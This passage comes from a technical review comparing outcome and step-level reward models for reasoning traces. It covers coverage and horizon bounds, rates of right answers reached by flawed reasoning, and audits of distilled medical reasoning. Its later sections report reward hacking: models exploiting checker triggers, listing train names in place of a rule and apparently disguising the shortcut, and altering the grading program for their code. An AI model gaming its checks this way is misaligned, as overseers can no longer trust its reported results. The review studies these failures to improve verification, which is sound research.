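where H is the number of steps, n the number of traces, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the training data contain that step in that situation.

To keep the error constant, the amount of data n has to grow in proportion to H³, where H is the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 100 therefore takes up to a thousand times as much data. This growth is polynomial, though many researchers had expected it to be exponential.

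The proof relies on different traces passing through the same situation, with many routes leading to it and many continuations leaving it. If the estimated rewards were badly wrong for some routes, errors in the continuations might cancel those errors in one combination but not in every one, so some traces would have the wrong total.

Written reasoning does not obviously meet this condition. If the situation is all the text so far, two traces that differ in one word can never reach the same situation afterward, so C compares whole traces. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that work token by token. Suppose training makes every step of some trace 1.5 times as likely as before. The ratio for the whole trace is then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, after 20 steps, and about 640 million after 50. The bound is reassuring only if traces that have established the same facts count as being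 in the same situation, and if the data cover those situations well.

The theorem also concerns how much reward a policy earns. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, a policy that reaches one through bad reasoning counts as a success.

Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of success after a step. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues prove that using this chance as a reward can lead training to a worse policy. Using the change in the chance instead always preserves the best policy. If a step raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%, the safe reward is 0.05, not 0.95.

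### When long traces defeat outcome labels

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion for long traces. Here the situation is the meaning of the text so far, so different wordings of the same claim count as one. Each further step blurs the difference between a good start and a bad one, because later steps sometimes rescue a bad start and sometimes ruin a good one. Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference that survives a single step. To tell from outcomes whether step t was good or bad, with a total error of at most ε, one needs at least

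n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

traces, where Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions are just after the step. If η is below 1, the requirement grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end.

Turned round, the formula gives the longest distance at which a given amount of data can be enough, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

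With a million traces and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η = 0.9 and 32 steps if η = 0.7. Doubling the number of traces when η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

The comparison therefore depends on η. If mistakes are never repaired and each later step is right 99% of the time, η is at most 0.99, and at that value the horizon is over 1,100 steps. A generator that often changes its approach might have a far lower η.

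The decay probably didn't cause the gap between the two reward models in Lightman and colleagues' study. Their traces mostly have ten or twenty steps, and the ORM had around a million traces. With Δ² = 0.1, a 20-step trace would exceed the horizon only if η were below about 0.56, which means losing nearly half of the signal at every step. Bad labels on lucky traces seem a likelier cause. Emadi's result matters more for current reasoning models, whose traces can run to hundreds of steps.

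The bound also assumes that outcomes are the only source of information about which steps are good. A pretrained model may already detect errors such as 4 × 12 = 46, as Uesato and colleagues' ORM apparently did, and the theorem does not limit how much that ability can help.

Sampling more continuations from the same starting point helps less than one might hope. If the results of W continuations have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

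W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 500 continuations are worth about five. This cap does not apply to estimating the success rate of one particular prefix, because separate random samples from a fixed prefix are independent. It applies when continuations share some hidden flaw and a researcher wants to draw a conclusion that reaches beyond that prefix.

Emadi's remedy is to check only some of the steps, so a person or a model would not have to judge every line. A check in the middle of a trace shortens the distance the signal has to travel, and even spacing works best if every step loses signal at the same rate. A 300-step trace with a horizon of 110 steps needs at least two intermediate checks.

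The two theories are compatible. Emadi points out that the coverage ratio in Jia and colleagues' theorem grows exponentially in the setting of *The Critical Horizon*, which puts that setting outside the conditions under which outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives bounds on how many traces are needed to learn a good step checker when each faulty trace is labeled with the position of its first faulty step, as in PRM800K. The bounds hold when the set of possible checkers is finite or suitably limited.

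### Comparisons on newer models

Recent experiments mostly leave human labels out and compare cheaper ones. Fan and colleagues, whose TIPS method trains a judge on final answers alone, had several reward models choose among the same eight traces per problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the traces, and the accuracies are averages over five maths benchmarks. All the trained models started from Qwen3-4B:

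| Method | Labels used in training | Finding errors (ProcessBench F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | None | – | 67.8% |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 final-answer labels | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| SCAN | Monte Carlo step labels | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking as a judge | None | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| TIPS, Thinking version | 3,200 final-answer labels | 85.2 | 73.3% |

At least one of the eight traces was right on 78.1% of the problems, which is the most that any method could score.

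SCAN, trained on step labels, is 20 points better than ImplicitPRM at finding errors but only 0.4 points better at choosing answers. Similarly, TIPS raised the judge's score for finding errors by 25 points but its accuracy in choosing answers by only half a point. Once a reward model is fairly good, getting better at finding errors seems to add few correct answers, at least with eight traces to choose from. Writing a critique before scoring made a larger difference than the source of the labels. An untrained judge that writes a critique first beat both of the trained models that do not.

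Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, take a different route from final answers to step labels, closer to what Jia and colleagues describe. Their method works like this:

1. Turn the question and each step of a trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Train a small network to predict from all of these whether the final answer is right.
3. Start from a blank trace, blend in the real one gradually, and add up how much each step moves the prediction. Together with the question's share, these credits sum to the total change.
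4. Keep a step's label, positive or negative, only if deleting the step from the network's input points the same way.
5. Add a second label that depends on whether similar steps in other traces led to correct answers more often than average.

A PRM trained on these labels scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. An ORM-style model, which gives every step the label of the final outcome, scored 35.5 with the same Qwen3-4B base. As the number of candidate answers to choose from rose from 2 to 64, the ORM-style model became less accurate on MATH-500 and on a set of college problems, while the PRM kept improving and reached 90.0% on MATH-500.

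Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming problems, where unit tests supply the outcome. They trained both models on the same 4,697 programs, divided into functions instead of lines of reasoning. With four candidate programs per problem, accuracy was 43.7% for the PRM and 43.5% for the ORM-style model. With 32 candidates, it was 52.1% for the PRM and 48.6% for the ORM-style model. The test has only 134 problems, so this 3.5-point gap is about five problems.

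Both models in these experiments learned from final outcomes, so neither had better information than the other. The advantage came from how the training divided credit among the steps. Some of the benefit that Lightman and colleagues attributed to step supervision may therefore be available without anyone labelling steps.

Which filter does better can also depend on the rule for combining step scores. In *SPARE* (2025), which labels steps automatically using a reference solution, PRMs sometimes lost to ORMs when a trace's score was the product or the minimum of its step scores. Using only the last step's score worked best. Lightman and colleagues had found that the choice between product and minimum hardly mattered, so the best rule seems to depend on how the labels were made. If a paper tries only one rule and reports that a PRM lost, the loss may be due more to the rule than to the labels.

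Evidence from other fields is still thin. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a test on data analysis, where a model works through a table or dataset in several steps. The researchers trained the model itself with reinforcement learning. With rewards for individual steps, it reached 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, and did better than a copy rewarded only for outcomes. The outcome-only copy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, by which time its outputs had become much less varied. Step rewards raised the model's chance of solving a problem within three attempts, but outcome-only rewards did not.

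## How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning, and whether it harms training

When researchers compare reward models by final answers, they count a trace as a success even if it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. These comparisons don't show how many accepted traces are sound, which depends heavily on how hard the problem is.

Suppose a generator solves a problem by sound reasoning in a share s of its traces, and reaches the right answer by luck or recall in a share u. A final-answer filter keeps both kinds, so the flawed share of the kept traces is

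u / (s + u)

With u = 0.03, this share is about 5% when s = 0.60 and 60% when s = 0.02. The filter is therefore weakest on the hardest problems, which are often where developers most want new traces. Drawing more samples does not change the share, because the numbers of sound and flawed traces grow in proportion.

Balancing a training set towards hard problems raises the share of flawed traces. Suppose each trace has probability s of reaching the right answer by sound reasoning and probability u of reaching it by flawed reasoning. With 64 traces per problem, 100 problems have s = 0.60, another 100 have s = 0.02, and all have u = 0.03. Keeping every trace with a right answer gives about 4,350, of which 9% are flawed. Keeping one of these per problem, chosen at random, gives about 196, of which 32% are flawed, because the hard problems now supply almost half the set.

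### An exact count on synthetic problems

The formula treats u as a constant, but u can rise as problems get harder. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on iGSM, a family of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, then asks how many organs a salt marsh has. The software that generates the problem records which quantities each result depends on, so a program can check every step of a trace.

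They trained a small model of 124 million parameters from scratch, using only valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length:

| Operations | Right answer, valid trace (s) | Right answer, invalid trace (u) | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

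As s fell, u rose, so the flawed share grew faster than it would have with a constant u. Some of the rise may come from answers being easy to guess. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a program that always answered 0 would score about 15%. Answers to competition problems are usually harder to guess.

At 23 operations, nearly half of the invalid traces did not parse, which is more a failure of form than an error in reasoning. About 51% of the invalid traces passed every check that uses the trace alone, including the arithmetic, and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Nearly all of these had a step that used the wrong quantity. In one example, a step adds A instead of Q, but the total is still right because both equal 21. Trace B in the ticket problem contains the same kind of mistake. Yuan and colleagues' Python filter would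 accept such a step because its arithmetic is correct.

### What human readers found

Ordinary traces have no such checker, so someone has to read them. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people review right-answer traces from general-purpose Llama models and mathematics-specialised Qwen models. The problems came from MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. A trace counted as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, made a logical or calculation error, or misunderstood a concept. Annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

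Some of the traces contain hardly any reasoning. On an AIME problem about pairs of subsets, Llama-3.1-70B's trace listed steps for counting the pairs, deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them before giving the correct answer, 245. Other traces contain a mistake that doesn't change the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used the wrong height when finding the last digit of a tower of powers of 24, but its answer was still correct because any such tower ends in 6.

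Wang and colleagues found false positives with every model, problem set and search method they examined. The search methods included best-of-N, a form of weighted voting and two tree searches guided by a PRM. Automatic and manual accuracy both generally rose with more samples, but the gap between them remained. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the false-positive rate was higher on harder problem sets, as the formula would suggest. Specialised training seemed to matter more than size. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

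Right answers reached by wrong reasoning distort pass@N the most, because it needs only one right answer in N attempts. When only answers were checked, pass@N was far above best-of-N accuracy, which suggests that a better reward model could find many more solutions. The gap was much smaller when people also checked the reasoning. For example, if each sample has a 0.05% chance of reaching the right answer by sound reasoning and a 0.3% chance of reaching it by unsound reasoning, 256 samples have a 59% chance of including a right answer but only a 12% chance of including a sound trace.

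This weakens the argument that a base model can already solve any problem it sometimes answers correctly, especially on competition problems, where Yue and colleagues could check only a few of the rare successes by hand. However, Wang and colleagues did not test models like R1, which write long traces and correct themselves.

### Six kinds of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked more closely at how flawed traces reach right answers. They had trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, and they sampled four traces for each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a list of failure types, which four annotators with advanced mathematical training then tested against the traces. They settled on six:

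| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
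| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In one printed trace, the model reached the right answer by luck. Each round of a process moves a point in three stages: a reflection, a shift and another reflection. The problem gives the point's position after six rounds and asks where it started. The model counted each stage as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds of this process always return a point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same position as undoing six, but the model never noticed this.

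To measure how reliable Gemini is as a judge, Mang and colleagues also had people label traces from a second model, which had been trained on a different reward. Across the two models, they counted 304 flawed traces among the 859 with right answers, or 35%. The share was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on the AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. These shares do not rise exactly with difficulty, since the AMC is easier than AIME, but only 71 of the traces were for AIME problems.

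These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. In the most common type of error, such as forgetting to rule out x = 0, a student might lose a mark, but the method still works. Wang and colleagues let their annotators overlook minor slips, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. Miracle steps and coincidences are more worrying for a developer choosing training data, because a model that imitates them learns nothing about how to solve other problems.

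Stronger models make the same mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems for which their 4-billion-parameter model had found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 each wrote one trace per problem, and people checked those with a right answer:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
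| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The problems were chosen for being easy to get right by bad reasoning, so these rates are not typical. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, since its traces were so terse that annotators could not always tell whether it had done the work. Many of the failures are gaps in rigour rather than nonsense. On a problem about the last digit of a very long sum, for example, traces from two of the models extrapolated from a repeated value without proving that the pattern continues. Newer models probably do better, although they are also given harder problems, where s is smaller.

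### Recalling the answer

Miracle steps are puzzling because a confused derivation should not produce a correct three-digit number. To test whether the model could get the number without any derivation, Mang and colleagues made it state only a final answer and used beam search, a method for finding high-probability outputs, to collect its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had written a miracle step and 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive.

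Guessing does not explain this well. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The rates were similar on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula or a function. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model saw many of the problems with their answers in pretraining and can recall an answer even when it cannot reconstruct the solution. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, and that the model may partly be using cues in the problem to narrow the range of possible answers.

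If they are right, u depends on the problem's history as well as its difficulty. Old competition problems have reliable answer keys, which makes them convenient for a final-answer filter, but a model is more likely to have memorised their answers. Newly written problems should give fewer false positives of this kind.

### Rewarding against a rubric

Mang and colleagues then tried to reduce these flaws through training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with criteria that any valid method could meet, and scored sample traces against it. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce these scores, and its score, divided by ten, replaced the final-answer reward. The rubric-trained model and the answer-trained model started from the same base model and trained on the same roughly 9,000 problems for 200 steps.

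The evaluation used "verified pass@N", which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of N traces has both the right answer and reasoning in which Gemini finds no flaw. On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% for the answer-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. Ordinary pass@1024, which checks only the answer, was also higher for the rubric-trained model, at about 84% compared with about 58%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the rubric-trained model also did better on the other three benchmarks.

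Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples and judged the final traces, so its preferences could favour the rubric-trained model. The human labels are some evidence against this. Gemini passed about 83% of the traces that people considered sound, whichever model wrote them, and rejected 295 of the 304 they considered flawed. But people had judged roughly a quarter of the traces it rejected to be sound, so the verified scores for both models are probably somewhat too low.

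The same labels show a smaller improvement than the headline figure. Among four traces per problem from each model, people found 251 right-answer traces with sound reasoning from the answer-trained model and 304 from the rubric-trained one. The number with flawed reasoning hardly changed, at 152 and 153, so the flawed share of right-answer traces fell only from 38% to 33%. Pass@1024 exaggerates the difference between the models because it requires only one sound trace among 1,024 per problem.

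The kinds of flaw did change. In a larger set that Gemini classified, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The rubric-trained model writes longer traces, which give it more chances to make harmless errors. On the problem about the moving point, it proved that two rounds cancel out, got the right answer, and then made a mistake in an unnecessary check. A strict step filter would reject this trace as well as the one that reached the right answer by luck.

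It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics. Gemini is a much stronger model than the one being trained, and Mang and colleagues did not test having it score the traces without a rubric, because that would have cost too much.

### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

Checking the final answer tests much less of the trace in medicine than in mathematics. For a multiple-choice question, the check covers a single letter and leaves the trace's claims about symptoms, mechanisms and competing diagnoses untested. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, examined what happens to those claims in distillation, when a model trains on answer-filtered traces from a stronger model.

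DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote two traces with a correct answer for each of 10,178 training questions from MedQA, a question set based on the US medical licensing exam. For 4.3% of the traces, the researchers showed it the answer because it kept failing. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all 20,356 traces.

For each of 1,273 test questions, the researchers took one trace from the model before this training and one after it, and split both into steps. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each step contained a factual error. For each step, it received the question, the correct answer and that step alone, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence.

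After fine-tuning, answer accuracy by majority vote over 64 traces rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but the share of steps that Kimi flagged also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The number of flagged steps per trace rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, even though the fine-tuned model wrote fewer steps. The gap in the flagged share remained when the researchers compared steps of similar length, which suggests that the model had not merely packed more claims into each step.

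Two clinical experts independently labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. One found an error rate of 22.8% before training and 35.8% after, and the other found 23.7% and 36.6%, an increase of about 13 points for both. They agreed on 82% of the steps (kappa 0.56). Their rates are well below Kimi's, and two smaller judge models gave even lower rates, so the increase is much better established than the error rate itself.

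The increase also appears on questions the model answered correctly. On the 784 questions where the traces from before and after training both reached the correct answer, Kimi flagged 22.1% of the steps in the earlier traces and 37.5% in the later ones. On one of these questions, the fine-tuned model correctly rejected an option but, while discussing it, confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

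A final-answer filter would keep all 784 of the later traces, while a step filter would keep very few. If 37.5% of steps are wrong and the errors are independent, a seven-step trace has about a 4% chance of passing. Errors probably cluster in some traces, which would raise the share that pass.

Flawed training data does not seem to be the main cause. Kimi flagged only 17.3% of the steps in DeepSeek's own traces for the test questions, far fewer than in Qwen3-8B's traces, even those from before training. When the researchers left out the traces written with the answer in view, the average increase per question fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a subset of 500 questions. Most of the increase therefore came from ordinary traces that a more accurate model had written.

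Jiang and colleagues argue that the smaller model learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to fill in the details. Every sentence of an expert-sounding explanation needs a fact to support it, but choosing better answers required much less. In 123 of the 159 questions that changed from wrong to right in the vote, the correct option had already been the runner-up, so a modest shift in probability was enough to change the result.

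The researchers also found evidence against a simpler explanation, that the fine-tuned model picks an option first and then invents a justification. Before writing any reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original model.

They repeated the audit with other models and subjects. Accuracy in the first two rows comes from a majority vote over 64 traces, and in the others from a single trace:

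| Test | Model | Accuracy, before and after | Flagged steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Qwen3-8B | 74.7%, 84.1% | 30.6%, 50.3% |
| MedQA | Qwen3-14B | 78.9%, 86.8% | 31.5%, 37.9% |
| MedQA | Qwen3-32B | 81.8%, 84.2% | 22.8%, 30.6% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| MedQA | Mistral-7B | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | Qwen3-8B | 59.6%, 59.4% | 32.2%, 49.5% |
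| MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | Qwen3-8B | 53.4%, 57.4% | 65.5%, 78.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen3-8B | 92.4%, 92.6% | 6.7%, 11.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Qwen3-8B | 92.6%, 94.6% | 9.2%, 8.6% |

The increase was smaller for the larger Qwen models. For Mistral-7B, both answers and steps improved, probably because it knew so little medicine beforehand that training gave it real competence. On ARC-Challenge, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate hardly changed.

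The GSM8K result is harder to classify. Errors rose there too, but DeepSeek's traces had a higher error rate (8.8%) than Qwen3-8B's own (6.7%), so Qwen3-8B's error rate may just have moved towards its teacher's. Jiang and colleagues saw the same mismatch on MATH, and they do not claim that the medical result holds for mathematics.

### Does a cleaner training set help?

The harm from false positives depends on what the training is for. A developer may want only accurate answers and never show anyone the traces. In other cases, people rely on the trace itself. For example, a doctor may read it, a safety team may monitor it, or another developer may train a model on it.

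For accurate answers, filtering seems to matter surprisingly little. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces for fine-tuning. To test filters, they generated 63,200 traces with DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the traces that remained. These are some of the results for mathematics questions:

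| Filter | Traces used | Average on eight benchmarks | Average on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |

Guha and colleagues found that verification did worse than choosing at random, and that for code and science the best filters did about as well as no filter. They therefore left the answers in their final set of 1.2 million traces unfiltered, and the model they trained on it was the best open-data reasoning model of its size at the time. Switching the model that wrote the traces from DeepSeek-R1 to QwQ-32B raised the average score by about two points, more than any answer filter did.

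Results from an earlier version of their dataset are more mixed. With verification, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 45.0 to 41.9, while the 32-billion-parameter model's rose from 62.1 to 64.5. Guha and colleagues say only that verification may hurt at one size and help at the other. They trained one model for each case, so differences of two or three points could partly reflect chance in training.

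Verification also changes which questions remain in the set. A teacher model fails most often on hard questions, so removing its wrong answers probably also removes useful hard questions. A similar loss may explain why dropping proof questions, whose answers the checker could not properly verify, lowered the smaller model's average from 41.9 to 39.4.

These filters all check answers, and none separates right-answer traces with sound reasoning from those with flawed reasoning, so they bear only indirectly on false positives. If traces with wrong answers do little harm, traces with right answers but flawed reasoning may do little harm too. That would be plausible for a strong teacher, since even a failed trace can consist mostly of good steps, as in PRM800K.

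Other researchers have damaged the traces on purpose. Puduppully and colleagues retrained their small model on iGSM problems with two kinds of bad trace. In "scrambled" traces, the opening sentences became a block of the same tokens in random order, followed by the rest of the trace intact. "Swapped" traces came from unrelated problems. The final answers stayed correct:

| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
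|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

No model trained on damaged traces ever wrote a valid trace. Light scrambling did not reduce accuracy, and the model trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, but a model that wrote no trace answered 88% correctly. Heavier damage hurt accuracy on longer problems, so a developer who tested only on familiar problems could miss most of the harm.

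Jiang and colleagues point to similar findings in earlier work on distillation, where the gains survived when researchers shuffled the reasoning or placed it after the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) damages the traces used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more systematically, across 361 training configurations that vary the type of error, its position and the share of damaged traces, from 10% to all of them. In one condition, every damaged example is a false positive, with a wrong trace and the right answer. The main result is that later reinforcement learning can repair the model's reasoning.

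A trace can also be poor training material without containing an error. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) reports that the text a model writes after reaching its conclusion is bad for fine-tuning. The experiments removed only that text and left the earlier steps and the answer unchanged. If the extra text is true, neither a final-answer filter nor a step filter would catch it. The answer-shown traces that Lee and colleagues tested are also harmful and also pass a final-answer filter.

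There is some evidence that checking the reasoning improves answers. Feng and colleagues got small gains from training on logic-checked traces, and Mang and colleagues' rubric reward raised ordinary pass@N. But if accurate answers are the only aim, the case for paying people to remove false positives from a strong model's traces before fine-tuning is weak. The teacher model and the questions seem to matter more.

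Flawed training traces matter more if people will rely on the traces the model writes. In the iGSM experiments, the model trained on lightly scrambled traces matched the original in accuracy, yet every trace it wrote was invalid. Models also copied subtler habits that answer accuracy would not have revealed. When all the training traces computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not, only 40% of the model's own traces on 15-operation problems avoided unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

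Training on clean traces may not be enough to make a model write clean ones. In the medical audit, DeepSeek's traces were much more reliable than Qwen3-8B's, but training on them made Qwen3-8B's steps worse. Filtering DeepSeek's traces step by step might have reduced the damage, but it would not have given Qwen3-8B the medical knowledge it lacked. A rubric reward avoids part of this problem because it scores the model's own traces during training. Mang and colleagues tested theirs only in mathematics, and a medical version would need a judge that can detect false clinical claims even when they are fluent.

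## What happens when a model is trained against the filter

Filtering a fixed set of traces once limits the damage a bad filter can do. If 1% of the accepted traces are bad, 1% of the training set is bad. Reinforcement learning applies the filter again after every update, to traces from a model already changed by the filter's earlier decisions, so a rare error can become more common.

Suppose 99.9% of a generator's traces are genuine attempts at the problem, and 10% of those pass the filter. The other 0.1% use a trick that the filter always accepts. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the trick's share grows from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91% over four rounds. A developer who filtered once and stopped would have a training set with 1% tricks. In practice the genuine attempts improve too, so the result depends on whether the trick spreads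 faster than they improve.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger a checker's errors than on how often the checker errs. In experiments they describe, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. This fits the example above, since a trick spreads only if it passes more often than genuine attempts do.

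Random errors do much less harm, because the model can't trigger them through its behaviour. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

### Passing the answer check without solving the task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a case outside ordinary mathematics. In each task, the model is given descriptions of trains, their cars and their directions, and must write a rule that explains the directions. If a train with a red car goes east and a train with a blue car goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the answer to the same trains and compares the directions, so it also accepts "train 0 is eastbound,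 train 1 is westbound", which contains no rule.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars but keep the colours. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models in the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families produced lists that passed the original check, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 of them at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Across all models, 40 of these answers came from the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 from the ten harder levels.

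These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model with different checkers. With the original checker, a gap opened midway through training between how many answers passed the original check and how many still passed after renaming, and it kept widening. When the checker included the renaming, the gap stayed near zero, so a better answer check fixed the problem here without anyone having to judge the reasoning.

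Some of the lists looked like rules, such as a condition that named particular cars one after another. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. It could also have happened because the prompt required an answer in the form of a rule.

A language model that checks answers can be very easy to satisfy. In one run described by Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to accept stock openings. In another study, models could alter the program that graded their code. Phi-4-mini ended up altering it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems properly.

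Training on filtered traces can also spread this kind of gaming to another model. In a third study, researchers fine-tuned six models on traces, only 1.2% of which contained it. Two of the six began to game the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

But training does not increase the use of every loophole. The weak tests in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised one model's training reward by 8.4 points without changing its accuracy on held-out tests, and the share of wrong programs that passed did not increase over 800 steps. Unlike an opening phrase, which works on every problem, a missing test case helps only with particular wrong programs for particular problems.

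### Scores that rise under random rewards

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gain from random rewards is surprising because rewards assigned by coin toss favour right and wrong traces equally on average. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

One explanation is that the model had memorised benchmark problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards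 Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised problems. It found a small gain on the newer LiveMathBench too, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to format its answers.

Another possible explanation is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favour tokens that were already likely, so training may strengthen the model's existing tendencies whatever the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the outputs are. It also notes that the experiments differ considerably. For example, one used a learning rate a fifth of another's and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens.

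*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader explanation, that random updates reinforce useful behaviour the prompt already elicits. The paper tests this by training an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens were accompanied by a maths instruction.

The explanations are compatible, and nobody has settled how much each contributes. In any case, a higher benchmark score after RLVR does not show that the model learned anything from the filter's verdicts. A control run with random rewards can test this, preferably on several model families and on problems newer than the models.

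### Does answer-only training make reasoning sounder?

Base models often overtake their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k when k is large, and Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the training adds no new reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that many of the base model's correct answers at large k are lucky. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which requires a trace with both a right answer and sound reasoning, as does Mang and colleagues' verified pass@N.

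They also prove that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of traces with sound reasoning. Sound traces reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with a lower probability β. For large groups, the average weights that GRPO gives them are

sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β) / σ

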